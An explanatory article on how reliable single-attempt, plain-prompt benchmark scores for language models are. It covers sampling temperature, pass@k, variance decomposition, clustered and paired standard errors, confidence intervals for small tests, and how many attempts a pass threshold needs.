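# Testing a language model with one attempt and a plain prompt: how reliable the pass rate is

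## What a single attempt with a plain prompt measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure what a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do. The simplest procedure is to give the model each question once, in plain words, and count the correct answers. The resulting percentage measures how often the model answers correctly in one attempt, with one wording of each question and one group of settings, though readers often take it as a broader measure of what the model can do.

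### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling program then draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer ends. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw near the start can lead to a different line of argument and a different conclusion. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may go through thousands of draws for a single question.

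Temperature controls how much randomness there is in each draw. At temperature T, the sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the answer to a question depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the right token has probability 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. At temperature 0.5, the right token's probability falls to about 0.31. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the model gets the question wrong every time. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the model would get it right every time at temperature 0. Temperature therefore changes the chance of success, raising it on some questions and lowering it on others.

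One participant in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* complained that some widely shared failures of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, came from testers who had set the temperature to 0. According to the participant, the model then kept repeating the same wrong answer, although sampling several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them would almost always have produced the right one.

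A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the way a provider batches requests as one cause. Batching can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

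### Items, attempts and pass probabilities

An item is one question or task in a test. An attempt is one independent answer to an item, which the model gives with no record of its earlier answers. A run is one attempt at every item in the test. A plain prompt is the question as it stands, with no worked examples, coaching or task-specific instructions.

The procedure described here is zero-shot with a single attempt. Calling it "one-shot testing" would be confusing, because in the research literature a "shot" is a worked example that the tester puts into the prompt. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) uses "few-shot" for prompts with several chosen examples and "0-shot" for natural-language prompts without any. A one-shot score is therefore a score with one worked example in the prompt, however many attempts the model had. Programmers, however, say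 that a model "one-shotted" a task when it succeeded on the first try.

The pass probability of an item is the chance that the model answers it correctly on one attempt under fixed settings. It depends on the model, prompt, temperature and scoring rule. A tester can't observe this probability directly, only the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that were correct.

Several measures summarise pass probabilities over a whole test:

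- pass@1 is the average pass probability over the items. A single run gives a noisy estimate of it, and the size of the noise is the standard error.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item is correct, averaged over items. For an item with pass probability p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts at an item are correct, again averaged over items. For one item it equals p^k.
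- Majority vote takes the answer that the model gives most often in several attempts and scores only that answer. It needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or option letters.

All four measures are equal when there is only one attempt, but they can differ greatly when there are more. Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of attempts also takes some care.

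### Two tests with the same score

In a hypothetical test A, every item has a pass probability of 0.3. In a hypothetical test B, 30% of the items have a pass probability of 1 and the rest have a pass probability of 0.

| Measure | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 30% |
| pass^10 | about 0.0006% | 30% |
| Items passed in both of two runs | 9% | 30% |

The 97% figure is 1 − 0.7^10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. The near-zero figure is 0.3^10, the chance that all ten pass, which is about six in a million. In test B, extra attempts don't change the result because each item either always passes or always fails.

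A single run cannot distinguish test A from test B. It gives one mark per item, right or wrong, and any pattern of marks the model could produce on test A would also result from a test like B in which the items marked right are the ones the model always passes. A second run is enough to show the difference. Of the items it passed the first time, the model passes only 30% again on test A but all of them on test B.

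The effect of a majority vote on test A depends on how the wrong answers are spread, which the table doesn't show. If they scatter over many values, each rarer than the right answer, the right answer will tend to get the most votes even at 30%, and with enough attempts the score climbs towards 100%. If the wrong answers are all the same, a vote over eleven attempts gets an item right only about 8% of the time.

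Real tests lie between A and B, with some items near 0, some near 1 and some in the middle. The headline score doesn't show how a given test's items divide among these groups, so that has to be measured separately.

### Typical, best and every time

Whether 30% is a fair figure for test A depends on what the tester wanted to learn. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once and acts on the reply needs to know what the model typically does. For that purpose, pass@1 is the right measure and 30% is the correct figure, if the test's prompt and settings resemble the user's own.

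A government body that wants to know whether a model could write working attack software needs to measure instead what the model can do at its best. An attacker can rephrase the request, try again and keep the one output that works. The 30% seriously understates this ability, since ten attempts raise the figure to 97%. Even the 97% reflects only repeated attempts with one prompt, and a better prompt or tools might raise it further.

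A company that plans to let a model issue refunds without supervision needs to know what the model gets right every time. The 30% score greatly overstates this on test A, where the model gets almost no item right in all ten attempts. On test B, the same 30% would have served all three readers equally well, at least for that prompt. A score is too low or too high only relative to one of these targets, so a complaint that a benchmark "underestimates" a model is incomplete until it specifies which.

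The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes similar distinctions, recommending mean accuracy for typical-case performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It cautions that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and the mean over attempts changes what an evaluation measures. It also says that a prompt that suits a model badly "tells you little" about what the model could do with a suitable one. Even for measuring typical performance, it recommends elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a capability. Businesses that deploy a model usually write careful instructions for it, so a bare question may be less typical of actual use than it seems.

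### The GPT-3 dispute of 2020

Much of the argument over plain prompts dates to the summer when people first got access to GPT-3. The logic of that dispute still applies, even though the model is long obsolete.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had spent weeks experimenting with GPT-3, tweeted that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where the model had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. A commenter copied the tweet into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion thread, on 18 July. That month, Arram Sabeti similarly argued in his essay *GPT-3* (2020) that a failed task proves only that the prompt did not work. He had run four slightly different story prompts five times each for the essay.

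Five weeks after Branwen's tweet, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, argued the opposite in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review. They wrote the openings of short stories and had GPT-3 continue them. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to go to court in a bathing suit. They concluded from such failures that the model understood very little of what its words meant.

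Marcus and Davis (2020) also published everything behind the article, so readers can check how strong the evidence from the failures is. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, they list 157 tests with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and call these counts "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game handled sensibly. They then ran most prompts once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 0.7.

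On some prompts, one of the two attempts succeeded and the other failed. Asked to continue a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 gave a sensible ending at temperature 0 but drifted to the founding of a cremation association at 0.7. For a dining table too wide for a doorway, it failed at temperature 0, where its solution was to saw the door in half, and succeeded at 0.7, where its solution was to take the table apart. In both cases the article printed the failure and left out the success. In the grape juice story, the outcome was fatal or at least alarming at both settings.

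Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that another wording would have worked, and gave an example. When they recast the grape-juice story as a question with two options, dangerous mixture or safe mixture, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will succeed. This is a good argument about reliability, but it does not address Branwen's claim, which was about whether any prompt would work.

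So the two sides were largely making different claims, which need different evidence. One genuine success establishes that the model can do a task under some prompt and some settings, and no number of failures refutes it. Ten straight failures would be good evidence that the pass probability under that prompt is below 0.3, but they don't rule out success under other prompts. If the claim is that the model does the task every time, one failure refutes it and no number of successes can establish it. Neither rule applies to claims about typical performance, because a single success or failure is only one observation of a rate. Marcus and Davis had solid grounds for saying that nobody should trust GPT-3's answers, but much weaker grounds for concluding that it lacked understanding, given how they had selected the prompts.

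The word "prove" in Branwen's maxim is too strong, because a success is weak evidence when a guess would often have succeeded too. Suppose a model either has learned to solve a four-option multiple-choice item, and passes with probability 0.9, or guesses at random. A correct answer multiplies the odds that it has learned by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, and a wrong answer divides them by 0.75/0.1, or 7.5, so the failure is the stronger evidence here. If the answer is instead a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a success multiplies the odds by 900 and a failure divides them by about 10. Failures are much weaker evidence when even a capable model passes only occasionally. If its pass probability on the whole-number item is 0.3 instead of 0.9, a wrong answer divides the odds by only about 1.4.

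By this standard, the recast grape-juice question was weak evidence in the model's favour. With two options, one correct answer can at most double the odds that the model knew the answer rather than guessed it. Retries weaken the evidence further, since pure guessing among four options gets at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94% of the time. The participants in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* worried about people retrying until they got a good answer and then sharing only that one. A success is the strongest evidence when the answer is hard to guess, the prompt contains no hint of it, and the tester reports the number of attempts.

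Publicity can also make a success less informative. The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) described a question about a spurious correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. The model had once answered it with nonsense but now gave the same sensible reply every time. The suspicion in the title is unconfirmed. But once a failed question has circulated, a later correct answer may reflect a patch or a published answer, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle similar questions that nobody has discussed.

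The blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that an earlier version had failed for Davis and Marcus, and it answered four correctly. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) then reran 80 prompts, with one attempt each, and counted 50% successes against 45% in 2020, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Some answers had got worse. In 2020 the model correctly worked out that six frogs, minus two, plus three, make seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only past failures can reveal improvement but never decline. The problem is worse than they suggested, because on a test like A the retest would show improvement even if the model had not changed. Of 70 items failed in the first run, about 21 would pass in the second.

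## How far the score of one run can stray by chance

If a model's pass probabilities on a test average 60%, a single run will seldom score exactly 60%. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. On a reasonably large test, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of that value about 95% of the time, so evaluators often report that margin on either side of the score as a 95% confidence interval. The standard error depends on the number of questions, the number of attempts, how much the questions differ, and whether the score is meant to describe only those questions or all questions like them.

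### Within-item and between-item variance

Suppose a test has N items and the model gets R independent attempts at each. Each attempt scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the item's pass probability. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when the model always passes or always fails. The within-item variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. Averaging the R attempts at each item reduces this variance to W/R.

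Pass probabilities also differ from item to item. The between-item variance, B, is the average squared distance of the pass probabilities from their mean. If someone built a new test by drawing N other items at random from the same pool, that test might be a little easier or harder, and extra attempts would do nothing about it. The pass rate on a randomly drawn item therefore has variance B + W/R, and averaging over N such items divides this by N:

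variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. But if every repetition of the test uses the same N items, their differences in difficulty don't make the score vary between repetitions, so B drops out and the variance is only W/(N × R).

If a model has a pass probability of 0.9 on half the items in a 100-item test and 0.3 on the other half, its pass@1 is 60%. W, the average variance within items, is the mean of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. B, the variance of the pass probabilities between items, is 0.3², or 0.09, because every pass probability lies 0.3 from the mean.

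| Runs | Standard error, same items every time | Standard error, new items every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Endless | 0 | 3.0 points |

A single run that scored 60% would have a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68% for these 100 items, and 50% to 70% for the pool they were drawn from. Smaller tests are much noisier. On a 30-item test where every pass probability is 0.5, one run has a standard error of 9.1 points, and about one run in 25 would score below a third or above two thirds.

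For right-or-wrong marks, B and W always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean pass probability. In the example, they add up to 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A single run with score s is therefore enough to estimate the standard error for new items, using the usual formula √(s(1 − s)/N). It is not enough to estimate the standard error for the same items, because that requires the value of W separately from B.

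The hypothetical tests A and B are the two extremes. Every item on test A has a pass probability of 0.3, so all the variance is within items. Every item on test B has a pass probability of 0 or 1, so all the variance is between items. With 100 items, both tests have a standard error of 4.6 points if the items are new each time. If the items stay the same, the standard error is still 4.6 points for test A but zero for test B. To estimate W, it is enough to attempt every item twice and halve the share of items on which the two attempts disagree. In the worked example, that share would be about 30%.

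### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names these two targets in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items of a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the test. Only the within-item variance counts for benchmark accuracy, while both kinds count for generalized accuracy.

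The report applies the distinction to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (assorted reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √N. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, intervals calculated this way are valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

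Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a method long used in other fields. Such a model usually treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms, such as one for the language model's ability and one for the item's difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions being right, though evaluators can check some of these against the data.

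The method also separates the two variances. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but that their performance varied more across the table questions. The table task was therefore closer to test B and the logic task closer to test A, despite their similar scores.

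The right target depends on the purpose of the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that people rarely care about the fixed items themselves, except in cases such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. I would treat the alternative, generalized accuracy, with caution because it assumes a random draw of questions that almost never took place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the population of questions as hypothetical and unseen. Benchmark authors choose their questions, but the standard error formula covers only the chance variation from a random draw. If they favoured unusual or difficult questions, the error for the wider population can be much larger than the standard error suggests.

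### How much repetition helps

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends asking each question several times and computing the standard error from the question averages. In his example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-item variance B is 1/12 and the within-item variance W is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. In this example, no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because repetition doesn't reduce B. If the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, the evaluator can use the probability of the right token as the score, which removes the within-item variance without repeated attempts. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

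Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the same formula from a hierarchical model. Each item's pass probability is drawn from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each attempt at the item succeeds with that probability. For n items and k attempts per item, the variance of the score is σ²/n + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk), where σ² is B and μ − μ² − σ² is W. They also used repeated attempts to estimate each item's pass probability, which helped them look for faulty questions. They inspected 18 grade-school maths problems that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong but answered consistently, and found that eight were mislabelled or ambiguous.

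Repeated runs can reduce the variance of a generalized accuracy estimate by at most a factor of 1 + W/B, the ratio of the variance with one run to the variance with unlimited runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call this factor the variance ceiling. In the worked example it is 2.67, so repetition can at best lower the standard error from 4.9 to 3.0 points.

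Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling by giving 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They excluded two models with irregular settings from the pooled figures. For the other 14, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited attempts at each problem would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most, because the models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. That left little variation between attempts at the same problem to average away.

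These low ceilings don't hold everywhere. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and point out that higher temperatures, or a test with more items of middling difficulty, would raise the ceiling. Older data from Zhang and colleagues support this. They sampled 50 answers per item at temperature 0.7 from four open models released in 2024. Comparing their standard errors with those of a single random run with the same score gives ceilings from about 1.2, for Llama 3.1 70B on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, to about 4, for the much smaller Ministral 8B on the reasoning benchmark MuSR. An evaluator therefore has to measure the ceiling for each model, test and temperature. According to Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate.

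Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove within-item variance, although doing so may take less compute than repeated attempts. Suppose each item in the worked example is a choice between two single-token answers. At temperature 0, the pass probabilities of 0.9 become 1 and those of 0.3 become 0. W falls to 0, but the score falls from 60% to 50% and B rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The standard error for generalized accuracy becomes 5.0 points, slightly larger than before, and repeating the attempts can no longer reduce it. Wang observed a similar shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Between-item noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-item noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

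Pooling repeated runs is a common mistake. In the worked example, treating five runs of 100 items as 500 separate observations would give a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct figure is 1.7 for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalized accuracy. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, pooled intervals were typically about twice as wide as they should have been for benchmark accuracy and about half as wide as they should have been for generalized accuracy. GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of attempts, had a pooled interval 8.6 points wide. The correct widths were 4.1 points for the 99 problems themselves and 18.2 points for problems like them.

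### Items that share a source

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are independent draws. Many tests violate this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one question into many languages. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten on separate passages. The grouping makes no difference for benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed and only the attempts vary.

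Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group. The term is positive when both items score above the mean or both score below it. With Anthropic models, this correction tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, but added only 10% on another reading test, RACE-H.

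A score can stray further by chance when many of the test problems are variants of the same few templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths questions into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small maths model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

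As a rule of thumb, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. Even so, taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

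Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, intervals from ten templates contained the true score 85% of the time. For 40 tasks from a single repository, intervals built the same way never contained it, because one repository cannot show how repositories differ. Qiu solves this by estimating ρ beforehand from other systems' published results. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified predicted the typical increase in spread to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

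### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take separate tests, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their variances. When they answer the same items, Miller recommends subtracting their scores item by item and computing the standard error of those differences. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so the subtraction cancels part of the between-item variance.

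Suppose two models both have the pass probabilities of the worked example, item for item. After one run each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.9 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 5.5 if the evaluator uses it. After five runs each, the figures are 4.9 and 2.4. The between-item variance cancels completely because the models have the same pass probability on every item, so more runs could shrink the paired error to zero.

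Real models agree only partly about which items are hard. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference of δ:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' pass probabilities, W₁ and W₂ are the models' within-item variances, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of attempts each model gets per item. The error rates set z₁ and z₂, which are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With ω² at 1/9 and no within-item variance, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 items. With 198 items and a within-item variance of 1/6 for each model, raising the attempts per item from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

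That is a much larger gain than the variance ceiling on LeetCode problems would suggest, and Wang found that it is typical. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings and found that within-item noise usually exceeds between-item noise once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, an older test with 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, given one attempt per problem and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

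The findings of Wang and of Zhou and colleagues are compatible, because scores vary much more between items for a single model than the difference between two similar models does. Repeating the test therefore makes a comparison of similar models much more precise, but adds little precision to a single score. Repetition still can't make up for a short test when the models are close. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons with five runs per model and still couldn't statistically distinguish 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

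### Small tests and the normal approximation

The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent quantities are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. If a model answers all 20 questions of a test correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. With 29 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%.

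In simulations where the true accuracy was known, 95% intervals based on the approximation contained it 92.5% of the time for tests of 100 items, and less often for smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

For one model with one attempt per item, they recommend one of two replacements:

- The Wilson interval uses the standard error that would apply at each candidate value of the true accuracy, instead of the one estimated from the score. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30.
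- A Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s passes and f failures, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20 this also gives about 84% to 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, another well-known method, guarantees at least the stated coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

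Bowyer and colleagues found no ready-made classical method that worked on small tests for grouped items or paired comparisons. Clustered standard errors also failed on these tests, while Bayesian models that included the grouping or pairing had the right coverage. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian models because it generated the data from the models' own assumptions. When they changed the true distribution of accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

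Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation is adequate on large tests. They argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how large a test must be, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute. I find this convincing for tests of a few dozen items and for scores near 0% or 100%. At 100 items with a middling score, however, the choice of interval matters far less than the errors described above. Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% means the interval is about 10% too narrow, whereas pooling repeated runs or ignoring shared passages can make it two or three times too narrow. The Wilson interval corrects neither of those errors, because it also treats every mark as independent.

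### More items or more attempts

An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts has to divide them between items and repeats. If the target is generalized accuracy and new items are free, one attempt per item is always best. With 500 attempts in the worked example, the standard error is 2.2 points for 500 items tried once, 2.6 for 250 items tried twice, and 3.5 for 100 items tried five times.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to allocate a fixed budget on the exam benchmark MMLU. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Repeating every call three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget first on more items and then, once the items ran out, on rewordings of the prompt.

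But good new items usually cost much more than another attempt. Zhou and colleagues show that if an item costs c times as much as an attempt, the best number of attempts per item is √(c × W/B). On their LeetCode problems, repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts are optimal only when it costs about 88 times as much. The worked example has relatively more within-item variance, so repetition becomes worthwhile at a lower item cost. If an item in that example costs as much as ten attempts, the best number is four. A budget worth 1,500 attempts then covers 107 items with four attempts each, for a standard error of 3.5 points, or 136 items tried once, for a standard error of 4.2 points. For a paired comparison, ω² replaces B and the sum of the two models' within-item variances replaces W, which usually favours more repeats.

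If the target is benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, and the evaluator should cover all of them before repeating any, because skipping items brings back part of the between-item variance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance added by using a random subset of M out of N items as (1 − M/N) × B/M, with B computed by dividing by N − 1. In the worked example, 100 attempts give a standard error of 3.9 points when all 100 items are tried once, and 7.2 points when 20 of them are tried five times each.

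Once every item has been attempted, further attempts reduce the standard error most on the items with the least predictable results. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, suggests attempting every item a few times, then allocating the remaining attempts in proportion to each item's estimated standard deviation. In the worked example, this would lower the standard error for 500 attempts only from 1.73 to 1.70 points, even if the evaluator knew the standard deviations in advance. The gain is larger on tests where most items always pass or always fail. But estimates from a few attempts can be wrong. An item with a pass probability of 0.9 gives the same result twice in a row 82% of the time, and its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the procedure would assign it no more attempts.

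A few repeat runs are worth having even when they hardly improve the score, because they show how precise it is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each and aims to estimate the average over all 4,400 results. If the model's results never vary within a task, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't know this without repeats and must report a wide interval. The paper's plan is to run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, for 1,100 runs in total. The fewer of those 220 tasks give two different results, the narrower the interval can be. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 runs picked at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

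## How many attempts a pass threshold needs

Standard errors describe a model's average over a whole test. To decide whether the model can do one particular item, a tester needs a pass threshold, which is the pass probability the model must reach to count as able to do the item. Researchers at Wharton have used thresholds of 51%, 90% and 100%. The tester has to judge from a limited number of attempts whether the model's pass probability reaches the threshold.

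One attempt gives very little information about the pass probability. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error, a pass shows only that the probability is above 5%, and a failure shows only that it is below 95%.

### Intervals for one item

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly s passes in n attempts is

C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of n. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians also call the exact interval, works backwards from this binomial formula. Its lower limit is the value of p at which s or more passes would occur just 5% of the time. Suppose a tester declares that a model can do an item only when this limit is above the threshold. A model whose pass probability is at or below the threshold will then get a wrong "yes" at most 5% of the time. This is 95% one-sided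 confidence, and the figures below use it unless they state otherwise. The upper limit works the same way, with s or fewer passes.

Seven passes in ten attempts give a lower limit of 39% on the pass probability, so they don't show that it is above 50%. A model with a pass probability of exactly 50% would do at least this well 17% of the time.

The Wilson interval gives a lower limit of 44% for the same result. It works well for the score of a whole test, but its lower limit is too high for threshold decisions based on a handful of attempts, so the exact interval is safer for them. After n passes in a row, the Wilson lower limit is n/(n + 2.71), so three passes give 53% and would clear a 50% threshold. But a model with a true pass rate of exactly 50% passes three times in a row 12.5% of the time, well over the 5% risk that the tester meant to accept.

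The Bayesian interval for a whole test starts from a uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), but a tester can start from any Beta(a, b). After s passes and f failures, the distribution becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). From the uniform start, seven passes in ten attempts give a lower limit of 44% and an 89% probability that the model's true pass rate is above 50%. The exact interval doesn't give the probability that the pass rate is above a threshold.

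The probability that the model's pass rate is above 50% depends on the starting distribution. After five straight passes, a uniform start gives a probability of 98%. If the model usually does badly on items of this kind, the tester might start from Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. The same five passes then give only a 21% probability, and it takes 17 straight passes to reach 95%. This caution is justified if the tester estimated the starting distribution from comparable items, but the exact interval is easier to defend if the tester guessed it.

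### Rows of successes and rows of failures

A model whose pass probability equals the threshold t passes n times in a row with probability t^n. To show at 95% confidence that a model is above t, an unbroken row of passes must be long enough to make t^n at most 0.05. The required length is ln(0.05)/ln(t), rounded up. If the tester decides beforehand to tolerate one or two failures, the number of attempts goes up:

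| Threshold to exceed | Attempts with no failure | With at most one failure | With at most two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The table has no row for the 100% standard, because no number of passes can establish it.

These plans protect against passing a model that is below the threshold, but they often fail one that is above it. A model with a pass probability of 95% exceeds the 90% threshold, yet it has only a 23% chance of passing 29 times in a row. With 61 attempts and two failures allowed, its chance of meeting the target rises to 41%. Missing the target therefore doesn't show that a model is below the threshold. A careful tester needs a third verdict, "undecided", for results whose interval includes the threshold.

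Similarly, if all n attempts fail, the upper limit on p is the value at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. For ten attempts that limit is 26%, so a user who gives up after ten failures may be abandoning an item that the model would solve one time in four.

For longer runs of failures, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the pass probability at about 3/n after n failures and no passes. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The limit is about 3% after a hundred failures and about 0.3% after a thousand. After ten, the rule gives 30%, somewhat above the exact 26%. A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The 3 in the rule becomes 3.7, and the exact limit after ten failures rises to 31%.

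Measuring a pass probability takes more attempts than placing it above or below a distant threshold. For a two-sided 95% margin of d around a rate near p, the normal approximation gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

When the pass rate is near 50%, estimating it with a margin of error of 10 points takes about 97 attempts, and a margin of 5 points takes about 385. Halving the margin always quadruples the attempts needed. A margin of one point would take about 9,600 attempts at a single item, which explains why evaluators rarely report precise pass probabilities for individual items.

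### Wrong verdicts near the threshold

Many testers skip the interval and use the simpler rule that a model can do an item if it passes more than half of its attempts. With one attempt, that single result decides. A model with a pass probability of 0.6 on an item is above the 50% threshold, but with one attempt it will wrongly be judged unable to do the item 40% of the time. Five attempts reduce this error rate only to 32%, and 25 attempts reduce it to 15%.

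| True pass probability | Wrongly failed with 1 attempt | With 5 attempts | With 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | almost 0% |

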